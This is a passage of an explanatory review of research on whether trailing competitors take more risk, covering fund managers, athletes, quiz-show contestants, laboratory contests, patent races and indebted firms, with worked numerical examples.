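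Basak and Makarov reach the same prediction without managers having to guess what their rivals will do. Their model has so many managers that none can affect the industry's average return. New money is a convex function of how far a fund finishes above or below that average, so each manager wants to be as different from the average as possible. Managers can hold shares or bonds, which have the same expected return, but they can't sell short (sell borrowed assets to bet on a fall in price).

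Suppose the average fund has £100 at mid-year and holds half of it in shares, whose return has a standard deviation of 20%. A winning fund has £110. If it puts everything in shares, it has £60 more in them than the average fund, and the standard deviation of its result relative to the average is £12. If it holds only bonds, it has £50 less in shares, and the standard deviation is £10. The winner therefore chooses shares. For a losing fund with £90, the standard deviation is £8 with shares and £10 with bonds, so it chooses bonds. In general, a fund holds shares if its mid-year value is at least twice the average fund's holding of shares.

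The losing fund's own return no longer varies in this example, but the fund has made the largest bet open to it relative to its rivals. It will move up the rankings if the market falls and down if the market rises. Whether trailing funds take more risk in this case depends on whether a researcher measures a fund's total volatility or how far its returns differ from those of other funds. The original test used total volatility.

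The prediction does not hold for every manager. In Basak and Makarov's model, managers who dislike risk enough hardly react to their interim rank. Among those who care most about attracting new money, winners still choose the more volatile portfolio when the ban on short-selling is lifted, so the ban simplifies the argument but isn't essential to it.

Basak and Makarov argue that researchers who found that leading managers took more risk were wrong to count this as evidence against tournaments. They have a point, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because if a tournament can make either the leader or the laggard take more risk, finding that one of them did is weak evidence of a tournament.

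### Results that change with the period

Some published studies find that trailing managers increase risk relative to leading managers, some find the opposite, and some find both. The table shows how the total volatility of trailing funds changed relative to that of leading funds.

| Study | Funds | Period | Trailing funds' relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | US growth | 1980–1985 | No significant change |
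| Brown and colleagues | US growth | 1986–1991 | Rose |
| Busse | US equity | 1985–1995 | No rise |
| Melton and colleagues | Global and international | 1989–1997 | No consistent change |
| Jans and Otten | UK equity | 1989–1996 | Rose |
| Jans and Otten | UK equity | 1997–2003 | Fell |
| Karoui and Meier | US equity | 1991–2000 | Fell |
| Karoui and Meier | US equity | 2001–2010 | Rose |

Jans and Otten suggest that managers learned from the 1996 paper that losers gamble, and that winners then began to take more risk in anticipation, as in Taylor's model. The timing fits this explanation, but 1996 was also the midpoint of their sample, and the second half includes the falling markets of 2000 to 2002, when sorting bias would produce the same reversal. The US figures also show the opposite change, with losers becoming relatively riskier only after 2000.

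*Changes in Mutual Fund Flows and Managerial Incentives* contradicts that US pattern, finding that before 2000 low performers took more risk towards the end of the year, but afterwards they did not. It links the change to investors, since managers shifted risk less when new money became less concentrated on the best performers. Melton and colleagues suggest a related reason for their own weak results, which is that people buy international funds mainly to spread their investments and so may care less about the rankings. Both accounts are plausible, but neither explains why two studies of US funds disagree about the decade in which trailing managers took more risk.

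### Evidence from managers' contracts

A sharper test compares managers who stand to gain from taking risk with managers who don't. Lee and colleagues did this for 3,265 US equity funds between 2000 and 2013, using each fund's disclosures about how it paid its managers. More than 79% of managers had a bonus that depended on beating a stated benchmark, such as a share index, with no penalty for falling short.

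Taking more risk raises the expected value of such a bonus most when the fund is close to its benchmark. In the normal model of the previous section, suppose the bonus is proportional to the fund's lead over the benchmark, with nothing for a shortfall. If the expected lead is d and its standard deviation is σ, adding one point to σ raises the average lead, counting shortfalls as zero, by φ(d/σ) points. With a σ of 5, that is 0.40 points for a fund expected to finish level with its benchmark and 0.05 points for one expected to finish 10 points ahead or 10 points behind.

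As this predicts, managers with a clear benchmark and a bonus shifted risk the most when they were close to the benchmark at mid-year, while those without performance pay did not. The effect vanished when the researchers assigned benchmarks at random. Once they accounted for distance from the benchmark, the rewards from attracting new investors no longer explained the changes in risk. They estimated that the risk shifting cost investors about $26 billion a year.

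Lee and colleagues also matched funds with performance contracts to similar funds without them, and they interpret the difference as the effect of the contract. Matching accounts only for observable characteristics, so bolder managers may still have sought out jobs with bonuses. Even so, neither Busse's autocorrelation nor sorting bias easily explains why the pattern should depend on the terms of a manager's contract.

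This result supports the idea that convex pay encourages managers to take more risk, but not the idea that being behind does. A manager slightly ahead of the benchmark has as much reason to add risk as one slightly behind, because the bonus keeps growing with the margin. In a winner-take-all contest, by contrast, the manager who was ahead would avoid risk.

The mutual fund literature therefore no longer supports the general claim that managers who trail at mid-year take more risk. The original effect depends on the years studied and the measure used, and most of it disappears when researchers look at what managers bought and sold. The evidence that leaders protect a large lead is better, though it comes mainly from one study and the average change is small. Trailing managers sometimes seem to take more risk, especially when their jobs are either safe or almost certainly lost. The many managers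 between these extremes may fear dismissal as much as they hope for a bonus.

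## Do athletes and game players who trail take more risk?

Risk-taking is easier to study in sport than among fund managers. Competitors can see where they stand on a scoreboard, the rules fix what each place is worth, and observers can often identify a risky choice before anyone knows the outcome. For example, a coach who swaps the goalkeeper for an attacker takes a risk whether or not the other team scores. Athletes also compete many times, so researchers can compare the same athlete's choices when ahead and when behind.

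### What weightlifters choose to attempt

A weightlifter makes three attempts at the snatch and three at the clean and jerk. The final score is the sum of the heaviest successful lift in each. A failed lift adds nothing, so the weight an athlete announces before each attempt shows how much risk they mean to take.

Genakos and Pagliero collected 41,550 observations on 3,763 weightlifters from the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. The success rate fell from 73% on the first snatch to 40% on the third, and from 81% to 32% in the clean and jerk. So many attempts failed that an athlete's best and worst positions in one competition were 6.4 places apart on average. Genakos and Pagliero could therefore compare the weights the same athlete announced at different ranks on the same day, so differences in ability or training cannot explain the results. They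 also accounted for the previous attempt, because athletes may not lower the weight and must add at least a kilogram after a success.

Athletes announced heavier weights when they were behind than when they led, and the difference was largest in sixth place. The table shows how much more weight athletes announced at each rank than the same athletes did in first place.

| Interim rank | Extra weight announced |
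|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.40 kg |
| 3rd | 0.50 kg |
| 4th | 0.74 kg |
| 6th | 0.89 kg |
| 8th | 0.81 kg |
| 10th | 0.77 kg |
| 13th | 0.56 kg |

Below 17th place, athletes took no more risk than they did in the lead, so a graph of risk against rank forms an inverted U. The table probably understates the effect, because rank also depends on an athlete's earlier choices and results. When Genakos and Pagliero corrected for this, the extra weight in sixth place rose to at least 1.8 kg, about half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. The added risk is still modest. Each extra kilogram lowers the chance of success by about one percentage point, so an athlete in sixth place accepts a risk of failure about two points higher than in first.

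The largest differences between neighbouring ranks come where the rewards change most. These are between first and second place, since the leader cannot move up, and between third and fourth, since the athlete in fourth has no medal to lose. Athletes also announced 1.2 kg more when the rival above was close and the rival below was far away, and 1.2 kg less when the rival below was close and the rival above was far away. Each situation accounted for only about one attempt in twenty, but the results are hard to explain unless athletes or their coaches were thinking about rank.

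Genakos and Pagliero suggest that athletes further down the ranking take less risk because the medals are out of reach. A successful lift moved the athlete in tenth place up 1.6 places on average. In the simple probability model, a competitor who is far behind gains little from a gamble but should still take it. Weightlifters may be more cautious than the model predicts because they place some value on a respectable finish, which a failed lift would put at risk.

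The leaders also performed worse. At a given weight, an athlete was at least ten percentage points more likely to succeed from sixth place than from first. Success rates were 13 points lower at the Olympics and World Championships than at the less prestigious European Championships, and about 14 points lower when an unusually large share of the field had similar scores. Tiredness from earlier lifts barely changed the effect of rank. Genakos and Pagliero think psychological pressure is the most likely explanation, although they leave open how it works. They report similar results for competitive diving.

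Studies that infer risk from results can be misleading. Leading weightlifters chose lighter weights but were still more likely to fail. A researcher who saw only the failed lifts might have concluded that the leaders were taking more risk.

### Whether the gamble pays in team sports

Handball coaches can swap the goalkeeper for an extra attacker, and back, whenever they like. Neuberg and Thiem (2022), in *Risk-taking in contests with heterogeneous players and intermediate Information*, used this choice to measure risk in 611 matches from two seasons of Germany's top division. They left out attacks during a suspension, when a coach may only want to make up for a missing player. Trailing teams used the extra attacker more often, as did weaker teams, judged by the final league table.

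For most of the match, trailing underdogs took more risk than trailing favourites, perhaps because favourites expected to recover through ordinary play and still had time to do so. Towards the end, trailing favourites took more risk than trailing underdogs. Neuberg and Thiem suggest that favourites are especially keen to avoid an unexpected defeat.

Underdogs benefited from taking more risk over the match as a whole, while favourites that did so lost more often. Near the end, however, only trailing favourites benefited from taking more risk. A favourite that takes more risk early gives up some of its advantage as the better team, but that advantage matters little once there is no time left to use it.

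A basketball team can take more risk by attempting more three-point shots. A team that makes half its two-point shots and a third of its three-point shots averages one point per shot with both, but the variance is 1 for a two-point shot and 2 for a three-point shot. This matches the rough doubling that Goldman and Rao describe in *Live by the Three, Die by the Three?* They argue that a trailing team should value this extra variance more as time runs out.

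Grund, Höcker and Zimmermann, in *Risk Taking Behavior in Tournaments*, used data from the 2007–08 National Basketball Association (NBA) season to test whether trailing teams take more risk. Trailing teams attempted a larger share of their shots from three-point range, but the change was mostly inefficient, except for teams that were far behind.

A trailing basketball team can benefit from the higher variance of three-point shots, but a small fall in accuracy is enough to remove the benefit. Suppose a team is 8 points behind, each side has ten shots left, and the leader attempts only two-point shots. Under a normal approximation, the trailing team wins 3.7% of the time with two-point shots and 7.2% with three-point shots, provided it still makes a third of them. If defenders expect the long shots and the success rate falls to about 28%, the advantage disappears.

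Coaches don't always gamble when, in theory, they should. Böheim, Freudenthaler and Lackner, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Gender Differences in Risk-Taking* (2016), found that NBA teams took more risk late in a match when a successful gamble could win it. Women's professional teams took less risk in that situation, and the gap between men and women grew as time ran out. The men's teams did not take more risk when failure would eliminate them from the tournament, although a team that is already losing would be eliminated anyway. They may have held back because coaches fear blame for a gamble that visibly fails, much as fund managers fear dismissal.

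In *Leading-effect vs. Risk-taking in Dynamic Tournaments*, Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach (2013) examined whether football teams with "nothing to lose" after the first of two matches took more risk in the second. They found no evidence that the threat of elimination changed how teams played.

Match-play golf should encourage risk-taking, because players compete to win individual holes and losing a hole badly counts the same as losing it narrowly. Ozbeklik and Smith (2017), in *Risk taking in competition*, studied 579 professional matches and more than 18,000 holes from 2003 to 2013. Neuberg and Thiem report that the less able golfers in this study took more risk, as measured by how much their scores varied and how many holes they conceded. That supports the prediction that underdogs take more risk, but both measures partly depend on how well the golfer played. A weaker golfer's scores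 might vary more than a stronger one's even when both choose the same shots.

### Pressure from the competitor behind

Drivers in American stock-car racing seem to take more risk when rivals are close behind them in the rankings than when rivals are close ahead. Bothner, Kang and Stuart (2007), in *Competitive Crowding and Risk Taking in a Tournament*, measured risk by crashes in the Winston Cup series from 1990 to 2003. A driver was more likely to crash when several lower-ranked drivers were close enough to overtake him in the rankings. Close rivals above him had a smaller effect. Those below mattered most when the rankings changed little from race to race, perhaps because a lost place was then hard to win back.

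This looks like the opposite of weightlifting, where athletes chose lighter weights when the rival below was close and the rival above was far away. To defend a position, a weightlifter can make a safe lift and wait, while a driver under threat may have to race harder to earn enough points.

The difference may also come from how the studies measured risk. Drivers can crash because they chose to take a risk, made a mistake under pressure or were hit by someone else. Weightlifters failed more often when they had many close rivals, so some of the extra crashes could be mistakes. The stock-car results are therefore weaker evidence about risky choices than the weightlifters' announcements, but they suggest that a competitor can have reasons to take risks without being near the bottom.

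### Why quiz-show leaders took needless risks

In the final round of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, each contestant bets any part of their winnings on one last question. They gain the amount they bet if they answer correctly and lose it if they don't. In an ordinary game, contestants aim to finish first. In the opening round of the show's Tournament of Champions, however, the four highest-scoring losers also reach the semi-finals.

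Boyle and Shapira used this rule in *The Liability of Leading* to study what competitors pay attention to. They extended the variable risk preferences model, in which a person's willingness to take risks depends on which of two reference points they have in mind. The aspiration point is the result the person hopes to achieve, and the survival point is the level below which they are out of the contest. In the tournament, these correspond to winning the game and earning enough to qualify. A contestant who is thinking about winning may place a large bet, while one who already has enough to qualify and is thinking about survival will protect that total.

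Boyle and Shapira found that leaders focused on the aspiration point, while followers shifted their attention between the two points. They attribute the difference to the mental demands of each position and to what others expect of a leader. Leaders therefore took excessive risks to stay in front, which Boyle and Shapira call the liability of leading.

The data came from 55 games in 11 tournaments between 1990 and 2001, according to HuffPost Canada. A contestant with $8,000 had an 80% chance of qualifying without winning, and one with $9,300 was almost certain to qualify. Interviews confirmed that contestants knew these figures. Even so, more than half of the leaders bet to win, and 56% of those bets ended in elimination.

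One game from 2001 shows how this could happen. Michelle led with $7,800, and Ryan was second with $7,000. Michelle bet $6,201, enough to finish $1 ahead if Ryan doubled his money. Ryan bet only $1,000, to reach $8,000. Both answered wrongly, and Ryan won with $6,000 to Michelle's $1,599. If Michelle had bet the $200 she needed to reach $8,000, she would have won.

Michelle's bet would have been sensible in an ordinary game, where only first place counts, and may have been defensible in the tournament if she was confident of the answer. A leader who has $8,000 and bets nothing has at least an 80% chance of qualifying, so risking most of that total makes sense only for someone more than 80% sure of answering correctly. The 56% elimination rate suggests that many leaders did not meet that standard, though some had less than $8,000 and needed to bet something.

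The clearest mistakes came from leaders who had at least $9,300. A bet could only reduce their chance of qualifying, yet 43% of them bet. They were protecting their lead in the game, although they only needed to stay in the tournament. Some of these bets may have been too small to matter, and a champion might also value winning for its own sake. But the finding goes against the prediction that leaders protect what they have.

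### Laboratory contests between two players

In a laboratory, luck can decide who falls behind, so trailing players don't differ in ability from leading ones. *Rational Long Shot in Dynamic Tournaments with Interim Performance Feedback* (Lee, 2012) used a 24-round contest in which only the player with the higher final score won a prize. In each round, the players played three games of matching pennies, a guessing game that each should win half the time. Before each round, they saw the score and chose between two ways to earn points. The safe scheme gave one point for every game won, while the long shot gave nine points for winning all three games and nothing otherwise.

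The long shot averages 1.125 points a round (the thesis gives 1.25), compared with 1.5 for the safe scheme, but its variance is about twelve times as large. Towards the end, a player only one or two points behind should still play safe, because an ordinary good round may be enough. A player four points behind with one round left cannot win by playing safe, since the safe scheme yields at most three points. The long shot gives this player a 12.5% chance of winning.

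Trailing players took the long shot 74% of the time when the theory predicted they would, and 81% of the time when it was the better choice whatever the opponent did. When the theory predicted the safe scheme, players chose it 95% of the time. Lee also found two departures from the theory. Leaders who were close to securing victory mostly played safe, although in theory they should sometimes have taken the long shot to finish the contest. Trailing players who could no longer win usually kept taking the long shot, although it could not change who won. They may have cared about the size of the defeat or wanted to keep trying.

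This is a master's thesis and the players had small sums at stake, but it is strong evidence that people respond to being behind. It records their decisions directly, and their response depends on the score and the time left roughly as the theory predicts.

In *Risk taking and investing in electoral competition*, Kräkel, Nieken and Przemeck extended their earlier experiment, in which only favourites chose the level of risk, by adding treatments in which the underdog chose. The underdog was the player for whom high effort cost more, like a politician who has trouble raising money. Underdogs most clearly chose high risk when it affected only who would win, not how hard the players would work. They also chose it more often when their disadvantage was larger, while favourites in the same situation usually chose low risk.

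Weightlifters, by contrast, became more cautious when they were far behind. The results are compatible because the losing player in the laboratory had no respectable lower place to protect. Taking more risk also didn't worsen that player's average result, whereas announcing a heavier weight makes a weightlifter more likely to get nothing from the attempt.

### When the leader copies the laggard

A leader can sometimes defend a lead by taking the same gamble as the laggard. Nieken and Sliwka (2008), in *Risk-Taking Tournaments*, studied this in a contest between two players who choose at the same time between a safe strategy and a risky one. They varied the correlation between the results of the two players' gambles. The results are independent if the correlation is zero, and the gambles succeed or fail together if it is 1, as when two investors buy the same share.

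In the normal model, the variance of the difference between the leader's and laggard's scores is σ² if only the laggard gambles and 2σ²(1 − ρ) if both gamble with a correlation of ρ. The second variance is smaller when ρ is above 0.5, so a leader who expects the laggard to gamble should then gamble too, provided that the gamble doesn't lower the average score.

A leader who is 10 points ahead and plays safe wins 69.1% of the time if the laggard takes a gamble with a standard deviation of 20 points. If the leader copies the gamble, this falls to 63.8% when the two results are independent, but rises to 78.5% when their correlation is 0.8. With a correlation of 1, the leader is certain to win, because the gap never changes.

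With a correlation of 0.8, the laggard has a reason not to gamble if the leader will copy the gamble, so both have to choose at random, like the fund managers in Taylor's model. In equilibrium, each gambles about 77% of the time, and the laggard wins 23.7% of contests. An observer would see them taking equal risks, although each was responding to the score. Participants in Nieken and Sliwka's experiment mostly behaved as the theory predicted, and their choices depended on both the correlation and the size of the lead.

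### When more contestants lead to more risk

People may also take risks in a contest when they are level and have no reason to gamble. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), in *No guts, no glory*, designed a contest in which the best strategy was to take no risk. In groups of two or four, 192 students at the University of Stavanger in Norway played 15 rounds. In each round everyone received 100 units and could bet any number of them in a lottery with a one-in-five chance of success. The person with the most units after the lottery won a cash prize, and the others received nothing.

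Because most bets fail, participants have the best chance of winning if they bet less than everyone else. If three rivals each bet 50 units, a participant who bets nothing wins whenever all three lose, which happens 51% of the time. A participant who bets everything wins only 20% of the time. If everyone bets nothing, the organisers choose the winner at random.

Eriksen and Kvaløy varied the number of contestants, how much a successful bet paid, and whether participants learned the winner's total after each round.

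| Contestants | Learned the winner's total? | Payout on a successful bet | Average bet | Share of bets at zero | Share of bets at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 4 times the bet | 17.8 | 63% | 6% |
| 4 | No | 4 times the bet | 36.7 | 28% | 12% |
| 4 | Yes | 4 times the bet | 50.5 | 20% | 30% |
| 4 | Yes | 10 times the bet | 52.1 | 18% | 25% |

The average bet doubled when the number of contestants rose from two to four, although the best bet was still zero. Increasing the payout had no significant effect, which suggests that participants did not simply think the aim was to collect as many units as possible. Some may have failed to work out the best strategy, but that alone would not explain why they bet more against three rivals than against one.

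Since everyone began each round with the same amount, these participants were not gambling to catch up. This complicates comparisons between contests of different sizes, because having more competitors may increase risk-taking even when no one is behind. Participants also bet more when they learned the winner's total. The higher that total was, the more the others bet in the next round, even though a total above 100 could only have come from a lucky bet.

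## Do firms that are behind in patent races choose riskier research?

In a patent race, firms compete to make a discovery first. The winner usually gets a patent, and the others get nothing or a smaller prize (Doraszelski 2003, *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*). In theory, a firm that is behind has good reasons to choose riskier research, but there is very little evidence on whether real firms do.

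A firm in a patent race decides how much to spend on research and what kind of research to do. A drug company that has fallen behind could double its budget for a familiar type of compound, or move its existing budget to an untried type. Only the move to the untried type is risk-shifting. *Two Ways to the Top* models the two decisions separately, with firms choosing how much effort to make and whether to use a standard technology or a "crazy" one. Most other work on patent races covers only spending.

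### Why a laggard may give up

Doraszelski explains that in the earliest models of patent races, a firm's past research had no effect on its current chance of success, so no firm could be ahead. A firm that had worked for ten years was no closer to the discovery than a newcomer. Later models divided the project into stages, and the leader was the firm with fewer stages left.

If progress depends only on spending, even a tiny lead can make the follower drop out of the race. The leader can match any increase in the follower's spending and still finish first, so the follower stops immediately rather than pay for research that wins nothing. The leader can then finish at its own pace. Fudenberg and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, call this ε-preemption, where ε stands for an arbitrarily small advantage. They show that it can happen even when research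 is unpredictable, as long as the leader can make sure of staying ahead.

*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) contains a less extreme version. In each period a firm chooses no effort, low effort (one step forward) or high effort (two steps). In equilibrium, firms that are level both choose high effort. When one firm is at least two steps ahead, it chooses low effort and the follower chooses none. A follower that is only one step behind may still compete, because it can draw level by choosing high effort while the leader chooses low effort.

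Luck makes the follower less likely to quit, but it still makes less effort than the leader. In Harris and Vickers's 1987 model, as Doraszelski summarises it, each stage takes an unpredictable time, and the follower spends less than the leader and tends to fall further behind. The leader may be one success away from the patent, while the follower's next success only takes it to another stage. If that success would raise the value of the follower's position from £10 million to £30 million, and the leader's next success would raise its own from £40 million to £100 million, the leader stands to gain three times as much and so has more reason to spend. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) also finds, in a model without learning or immediate imitation, that as the gap widens, the leader's effort rises and the laggard's falls. Economists call this drop in the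 laggard's effort the discouragement effect.

### When a laggard spends more

In practice, firms that are behind don't always reduce their effort. Doraszelski gives the example of Intel, which promised to match the power consumption of a rival's new chip within about a year of the chip's launch in 2000. He shows that a follower may spend more on research than the leader if either firm could make the discovery at any moment and a firm's past research improves its chances.

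In his model, a firm's chance of immediate success depends partly on its current research and partly on the knowledge it has already built up. The leader's knowledge still adds to its chance of success even if it spends less. The leader also has less to gain from winning today, because its position is already valuable. Suppose the patent is worth 100 to the winner and 20 to the loser, and the race is currently worth 60 to the leader and 40 to the follower. Immediate success would add 40 for the leader and 60 for the follower, so an extra percentage point of chance is worth 0.4 to the leader and 0.6 to the follower.

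The result depends on whether each addition to a firm's knowledge is more useful than the last. If it is, a follower with little knowledge spends less than the leader at first and outspends it only later. A firm's response to a rival's progress also depends on the value of the patent. In one of Doraszelski's examples, firms cut their spending in response when the patent was worth little, but raised it when the patent was worth a hundred times as much. He suggests that heavy spending is more attractive when a rival is close to success, because the race will soon end and the firm won't have to keep it up for long.

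### Why a laggard may choose a riskier path

Unlike the firms discussed above, the two firms in Cabral's 2003 model choose how risky their research is. In every period of an endless race, each firm picks either a low-variance or a high-variance technology, and it makes no other decisions. Cabral proves that, under certain conditions, the leader chooses the low-variance technology and the laggard chooses the high-variance one.

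A deadline can't explain this result, because there isn't one. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) makes the reason easier to see with a related model, in which firms earn profits in every period according to the gap between them. The profits of a leader already earning the maximum can only fall, and those of a laggard earning nothing can only rise.

Suppose two firms compete in a market worth £100 million a year. The firm with the better product earns all of it, and if their products are equally good, each earns half. Each year, each firm has a 50% chance of improving its product by one step, independently of the other. A pound next year is worth 90p now. The table shows the value of each position as a steady annual profit.

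| Position | Equivalent annual profit |
|---|---|
| Two steps ahead | £86.5m |
| One step ahead | £74.0m |
| Level | £50.0m |
| One step behind | £26.0m |
| Two steps behind | £13.5m |

A firm one step behind gains £24 million a year by drawing level but loses only £12.5 million by slipping another step. If it can choose between a safe project that leaves the gap unchanged and a risky one that either closes the gap or widens it by a step, it should choose the risky one when the chance of success is above 34%. The leader stands to lose £24 million and gain £12.5 million, so it would need a chance of success above 66% to take the same risk.

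With those figures, the first step ahead brings all the profit. If the leader instead earns £55 million when it is one step ahead and £100 million when it is two ahead, and both firms care almost entirely about next year, the incentives reverse. By gambling, the leader could gain £45 million and lose only £5 million, while the laggard could gain only £5 million and lose £45 million. Cabral acknowledges that his 2000 result can fail in this way when the leader isn't far enough ahead.

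*Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Cabral and Anderson 2004, published in the RAND Journal of Economics in 2007) models a continuous race between patient players. Their choices affect how much the gap between them varies, but not its average. A firm's profit rises with its lead, up to a limit. Under these conditions, patient players play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind.

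Cabral and Anderson also give a simple condition under which both players choose risk while neither is far ahead, so that one soon comes to dominate. For example, if a price war leaves two evenly matched firms with £20 million a year each, while a dominant firm would earn £100 million and its rival nothing, an even chance of dominance is worth £50 million a year to each firm, so both do better by gambling even though neither is behind.

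### A worse path, chosen because it is different

In Cabral's 2000 model, laggards have another reason to avoid the obvious line of research. He imagines two laboratories, each looking for a better superconductor (a material that carries electricity without resistance) and deciding which ceramic to work on. If they choose the same one, it works for both or for neither and the gap between them doesn't change, so the laggard can catch up only by choosing a different one.

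Suppose the first material has a 50% chance of working and the second a 40% chance. A laboratory with no rival would always choose the first. But if the leader has chosen it, the laggard has a 20% chance of gaining a step by working on the second, and a 30% chance of losing one. Given the profits in the table above, that risk is worth taking for a laggard one step behind.

The leader wants to copy the laggard and the laggard wants to be different, so both choose at random, like the fund managers in Taylor's model. In equilibrium, the leader works on the better material 82% of the time and the laggard 18%. The gap between them therefore tends to grow, even though both laboratories spend the same amount. If the second material's chance of working fell below about 34%, the laggard would choose the same material as the leader.

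The laggard's choice makes the gap between the laboratories vary more, because their results no longer move together. Its project alone is slightly less risky, since the outcome of a project with a 40% chance of success has less variance than one with a 50% chance. A researcher who measured the risk of each project separately would therefore miss this added risk, just as a fund's total volatility may not reveal a bet against the rest of the industry.

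The argument also depends on there being only two competitors. Cabral compares it with sailing, where the leader of a two-boat race can protect its lead by copying its rival's every move, but has no such simple strategy against a fleet. He suspects the same is true of research.

### Gambling before giving up

A firm that is behind in a patent race may well take more risk even though it spends less on research. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* (1987) models two firms competing through two stages of innovation and finds that the leader invests more, while the follower is more likely to choose a risky path over a safer one that takes the same effort on average. A falling research budget therefore doesn't show that a firm is being cautious.

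In *Hail Mary Pass*, Liu (2023) adds the option of leaving the race. Firms pay a steady cost to stay in, and only the firm in front can make the discovery. Progress is steady on the safe path and varies on the risky one. Liu finds that the follower always takes the risky path, no matter how much slower it is on average, until it falls too far behind and drops out.

Suppose that in this model the prize is £1 billion, research costs each firm £50 million a year, the interest rate is 5%, and the leader expects to make the discovery in five years. Over a year, the standard deviation of progress on the risky path is half a year's normal progress. If the risky path is as fast as the safe one on average, the follower takes the risky path until it is about a year behind and then quits. If the risky path is 20% slower, the follower still takes it but quits when it is ten months behind. If the prize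 is doubled and both paths are equally fast on average, the follower stays in the race until it is about a year and a half behind.

Liu's follower quits as soon as it falls behind, as in ε-preemption, if the risky path becomes entirely predictable and has no speed advantage. The option to gamble, which the older models left out, gives a follower a reason to stay in the race instead of becoming discouraged and quitting.

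The leader sometimes takes the risky path too. When that path is moderately better than the safe one on average, the leader in Liu's model takes it only when the follower is close to quitting, hoping to make the follower quit. When the risky path is much better, both firms always take it because it is a good investment. In all these models a failed project harms only the firm that chose it, unlike in models of AI races, where one developer's failure can endanger everyone.

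### What firms do

There is much less evidence than theory on this question. IPdigIT's *Patent races* (2014) describes the literature as mainly theoretical and says it is hard to establish whether the models contradict the facts. Even identifying a patent race is difficult. An article on IPWatchdog, a patent-law website, says that discussions of patent races usually rest on theory alone, and its author claims that he and Jeffrey Kuhn developed the first method of identifying real ones. The research that cites *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* is also largely theoretical, and the tests of risk-taking in that research include the studies of weightlifters and football teams described earlier.

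Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, studied computer disk drive manufacturers and found that firms trailing the leader innovated more. The pattern remained after he accounted for differences in technological opportunity, limits on firms' access to finance and firm turnover. It was weaker where firms made drives for their own use or many new firms had entered, perhaps because rivals had less reason to react to each other. This is consistent with trailing firms trying to catch up, and is evidence against the idea that they usually give up.

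More innovation by laggards doesn't show that they took more risk. A trailing firm could innovate more by spending more on ordinary engineering, or by following a path that the leader had already shown to work, which is probably safer than the leader's own research was. To measure risk, a researcher would need to know how likely each project was to fail when the firm chose it, or at least how widely the results of similar projects varied.

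Disk-drive laggards did not always catch up. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* tested a racing model on the industry from 1977 to 1997. The tests supported the model's predictions that leadership persists in mature generations of the product, and that small firms sell their own innovations when they pioneer a new generation or improve a young one. A laggard's best opportunity may therefore come when the technology changes. Moving early to a new generation could well be a gamble, but the study examined who won the race and who sold the product, not how risky their research was.

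The study of real firms that comes closest to measuring risk suggests that leading firms take more of it than trailing ones. In *Firm Asymmetries and Sequential R&D*, Khanna and Iansiti (1997) used detailed fieldwork at every manufacturer of mainframe computers in the world to examine how ambitious a target each firm set for a stage of development. Firms with a larger market share set more aggressive targets, as did firms with more resources.

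Ambitious targets are usually harder to reach, so the leaders seem to have taken more risk. But a rich firm may reach an ambitious target as reliably as a poor firm reaches a modest one, just as a stronger weightlifter can safely attempt a heavier weight. The weightlifting study avoided this problem by comparing athletes with themselves, whereas Khanna and Iansiti compared different firms. A firm with a large market share also may not be ahead in developing the next machine. Still, Khanna and Iansiti's result is a reason not to assume that trailing firms do the boldest research.

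### Patent races in the laboratory

Experimenters can choose who is ahead or behind, but the main experiments have measured how much people spend rather than how risky their research is. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty*, tested the Harris and Vickers model and found little support for it. Leaders did not invest more than followers, unless the followers were heavily behind. Contrary to the theory, the race also did not drift towards a monopoly as the gap widened. Competitors who were level invested more near the end, but investment rose with progress in general, so this may have had nothing to do with the rival.

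Kassab and Xie's experiment supports the discouragement effect more clearly. In eight sessions, each participant played ten races against randomly chosen opponents, starting level, ahead or behind. Players put in the most effort when they were level, less when ahead and the least when behind. Those who started behind also won less often. The two players' effort choices fully determined their progress, which made it easier to see that a follower's position was hopeless. Luck mattered more in the model Zizzo tested, which may be why followers in his experiment kept investing.

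Kassab and Xie also describe an experiment by Aghion and colleagues in which stronger competition in the product market raised research spending by firms that were level with their rivals but lowered it for laggards. Neither this result nor the other two is about the choice between a safe and a risky project.

Carson and Graff Zivin asked participants to choose between research projects, though not in a race, and offered rewards that favoured high-risk ones. Most participants still chose low-risk projects and passed up better chances of a large payoff. Those who were more tolerant of risk in their personal decisions were more likely to fund a potential breakthrough. A trailing firm with cautious managers may therefore keep to safe research even when, in theory, it should gamble.

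## Do firms close to bankruptcy gamble to survive?

A company close to bankruptcy may have reason to gamble because its shareholders have limited liability, meaning they can lose the money they put in but don't have to pay the company's debts. Jensen and Meckling argued in 1976 that the shareholders of a company deep in debt gain at creditors' expense if it swaps safe assets for risky ones, as Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa (2019) explain in *In the Path of the Storm*.

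Suppose a company has assets worth £90 million and owes £100 million, due next year. If it takes a safe course that keeps its assets at £90 million, the creditors receive everything and the shareholders nothing. It could instead put all its money into a project with a 30% chance of leaving it with £160 million and a 70% chance of leaving it with £40 million.

| Course | Expected value of the assets | Shareholders expect | Creditors expect |
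|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | £90m | £0m | £90m |
| Gamble | £76m | £18m | £58m |

The gamble is a poor investment because it lowers the expected value of the assets by £14 million. But the shareholders keep £60 million if it succeeds and are no worse off if it fails. The creditors lose £32 million on average, of which £18 million goes to the shareholders and £14 million is the fall in the assets' expected value.

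In theory, the deeper a company is in debt, the worse the gamble its shareholders will accept. If the assets were worth £110 million, the shareholders would still prefer the gamble to the £10 million that the safe course would leave them. They would refuse it only if the assets were worth more than £118 million. With assets of £90 million, they would accept even a 1% chance of £160 million and a 99% chance of nothing, because that gamble is worth £0.6 million to them and the safe course is worth nothing.

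Unlike a trailing competitor in a tournament, who has to beat a rival, the company in the example only has to end up with more than it owes. If it fails, its lenders bear the loss.

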